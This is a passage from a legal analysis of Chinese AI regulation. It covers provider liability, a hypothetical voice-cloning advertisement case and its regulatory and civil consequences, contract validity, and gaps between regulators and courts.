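Regulators and the SPC both place duties on AI "providers", but the legal consequences of being a provider can differ. Under the 2023 measures, providers include companies that let other businesses use their models through a programming interface. Article 9 of the measures gives providers the responsibilities of online content producers, whereas Article 7 of the Opinions treats them more like platforms, which usually become liable for users' posts only after a complaint.

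In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, finds that Chinese regulatory documents do not clearly separate providing content from providing a service, so courts have trouble deciding which liability rules apply. He concludes that AI platforms are still network service providers and that courts should apply the notice rule to them by analogy, as the SPC later did for personality rights.

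But Xiong would require more of providers in some cases. If a prompt consistently produces infringing content, he thinks the necessary measures can include changing the model's parameters. Blocking the prompt takes less work, but a user may get the same result by rewording it.

Chen might argue from Article 9 of the measures that her provider produced the false accusation and should be liable for it even without notice. The argument has some logic, but it is unlikely to succeed by itself because regulators wrote the article to supervise online content, and a judge cannot base a civil judgment on it. She would do better to use the measures as evidence of what a careful provider does.

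The difference also matters when two companies are involved. Suppose Chen finds the accusation in a travel app that runs on another firm's model. Both firms may be providers under the 2023 measures. The app's operator can block questions about her in its own app, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. Article 7 of the Opinions refers only to the provider and doesn't say which company must act on a notice, so Chen should send hers to both.

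### One advertisement in two proceedings

Suppose a company that sells foot baths pays an agency 60,000 yuan to make and place an advertisement. The agency uses an app to clone the voice of Guo, a retired radio presenter, from his old programmes. In the video, the cloned voice gives Guo's name and says the foot bath cured his bad knees. Guo has never used one and did not consent. The app added an AI label, but the agency removed it before the company posted the video. Guo complains to the video platform, which deletes the advertisement the next day.

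He can also report it to the regulators. The cyberspace authorities can look into the missing label and check whether the app prompted users to obtain consent. The market regulator handles false advertising. If it finds that the foot bath does not cure knees, it can fine the company three to five times the cost of the advertisement under the Advertising Law. The fine here would be 180,000 to 300,000 yuan, none of which would go to Guo.

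To obtain money, he has to sue. The outcome could differ for each of the four businesses.

| Business | What regulators can do | What Guo can expect in court |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-bath company | Fine it for false advertising | Damages for using his voice and name |
| Agency | Act on the removed label and the false advertisement | Damages for making the clone |
| Voice-cloning app | Order it to add a consent prompt, and penalise it where a statute allows | Damages only if it was at fault; a missing consent prompt would help him |
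| Video platform | Check whether it met its labelling duties | Probably nothing, because it acted promptly |

Guo's claim over his voice does not depend on the missing label, since the clone was unauthorised either way. The label matters more to his reputation, because viewers who thought he was speaking may believe that he sells false cures. Buyers could also use the missing label to show that the company deceived them.

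The platform might have detected an implicit label in the file if the agency had left it there. But the label would have shown only that AI made the voice, not that Guo had refused permission, so the platform's failure to act on it would be fairly weak evidence that it knew of the infringement.

The regulators could help Guo with evidence. They can require the app's operator to hand over records that Guo cannot obtain himself. If they then issue a penalty decision stating that the app had no consent prompt, the SPC's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law requires a civil court to presume that this is true unless the operator disproves it. But Guo cannot count on this, because the regulators may have more urgent cases or may close the matter once the video is gone.

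Suppose the court orders the company to pay Guo 100,000 yuan and the market regulator fines it 180,000 yuan, but the company has only 150,000 yuan. Under Article 187 of the Civil Code, Guo should receive his full 100,000 yuan, leaving 50,000 for the fine. This priority helps him less if the company has already paid the fine when he wins his case, which is quite possible because regulators can act faster than courts.

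### What happens to the contract

The company now refuses to pay the agency's 60,000 yuan. It argues that the contract is void because the advertisement broke the labelling measures.

Under Article 153 of the Civil Code, a contract is void if it violates a mandatory provision of a statute or administrative regulation, unless the provision is not meant to have that effect. The labelling measures are neither a statute nor an administrative regulation. The CAC and its partners issued them by notice, so they rank below even a departmental rule. Breaking them therefore does not by itself make a contract void.

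Article 153 also voids contracts that offend public order and good morals, and regulators' rules can influence whether a court finds that a contract does so. Under the SPC's 2023 interpretation on contracts, judges consider how strictly the authorities regulate the conduct, along with the parties' motives and the social consequences.

The result depends on what the two businesses agreed. If Guo had licensed his voice and the agency had just forgotten the label, the contract would almost certainly stand. The agency would have to correct the video, and the company could claim for any loss the mistake caused. If both businesses planned from the start to pass off a fake endorsement as real, a court could well find the contract void. The agency could not then enforce payment, and the judge would divide any losses according to each side's fault.

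This distinction makes sense for ordinary business. A company may have hundreds of contracts that involve AI-generated text or pictures. If every missing label voided a contract, customers could use minor mistakes to avoid paying for work they had already received.

### Gaps between the regulators and the courts

Guo is fairly well protected because several rules already cover cloned voices. Supporters of an AI law can point to other problems that both regulators and judges handle less well.

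The 2023 measures call for supervision by category and grade, but China has no common scale of AI risk. Filing duties depend on whether a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the rules on human-like services also consider the number of users. The ethics measures require outside experts to re-examine three kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. Article 2 of the Opinions distinguishes general-purpose from specialised models and open-source from closed ones. A hospital's diagnostic system could therefore be low-risk under one set of rules and high-risk under another.

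An AI law could set categories that regulators and courts both use. The scholars' 2024 proposal, for example, would have created extra duties for "critical" AI. But a single risk scale would not remove every difference, because a companion app and a driverless lorry are both risky but need very different precautions.

The 2023 measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A firm could train a powerful model for its own use without the security assessment that a public chatbot needs. Personal information law, copyright law and the Opinions still apply to the firm, but a civil court acts only when someone sues, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

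The ethics measures narrow this gap because they cover AI research as well as public services. But they rely mainly on the organisations' own committees, with outside review for the riskiest projects. Zhang and colleagues would have put statutory duties on developers as well as on providers and users, which would be more reliable for models that could cause serious harm before their release.

Several regulators share responsibility for AI in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on most AI rules, but the industry ministry leads on ethics review and the market regulator handles advertising. The National Financial Regulatory Administration issued AI guidance with 32 measures for banks and insurers in June 2026. A bank that uses a cloned voice in an advertisement could have to deal with three regulators. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' 2023 model law proposed a single national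 AI office.

A single office would give companies and victims one place to go, but it would need to understand banking, medicine, cars and entertainment. Existing regulators have that knowledge, and they have tried to reduce duplication. Under the ethics measures, for instance, a project does not need expert re-examination if it has completed a filing that included ethics review.

According to Zhao, the Opinions address divided authority by calling for courts to coordinate with cyberspace and market regulators, police and prosecutors. This could help judges obtain technical information and prevent contradictory decisions.

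It also carries a risk. In a post about a court in Yantai that works closely with the local market regulator, Finder discusses research by the administrative law scholar Ma Chao. Ma found that such cooperation lacks comprehensive procedures and outside oversight, and raised concerns about judicial neutrality. If the voice-cloning company challenged its penalty, it might reasonably worry that the judges had already discussed labelling policy with the regulator.

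### Are narrow rules faster?

Defenders of the current system say that narrow rules can keep up with the technology. For example, the CAC published its draft rules on human-like services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The final rules were in force by July, about seven months after the draft, while the comprehensive AI law had still not reached the Standing Committee.

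The draft covered products that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final version requires *continuing* emotional interaction, which Han Kun reads as excluding ordinary customer service bots, question-answering tools and work assistants. Regulators narrowed the rules before they could burden thousands of businesses that had little to do with AI companions.

This speed is valuable for safeguards such as age checks or labels, where regulators can try a requirement and revise it. But it also means companies may have to follow several overlapping sets of rules for one product. Speed helps little with compensation, because the CAC cannot give a user harmed by a companion app a new right to damages, or make the provider prove that it was careful. The user would still have to bring a claim under the Civil Code, with the regulators' rules as evidence.
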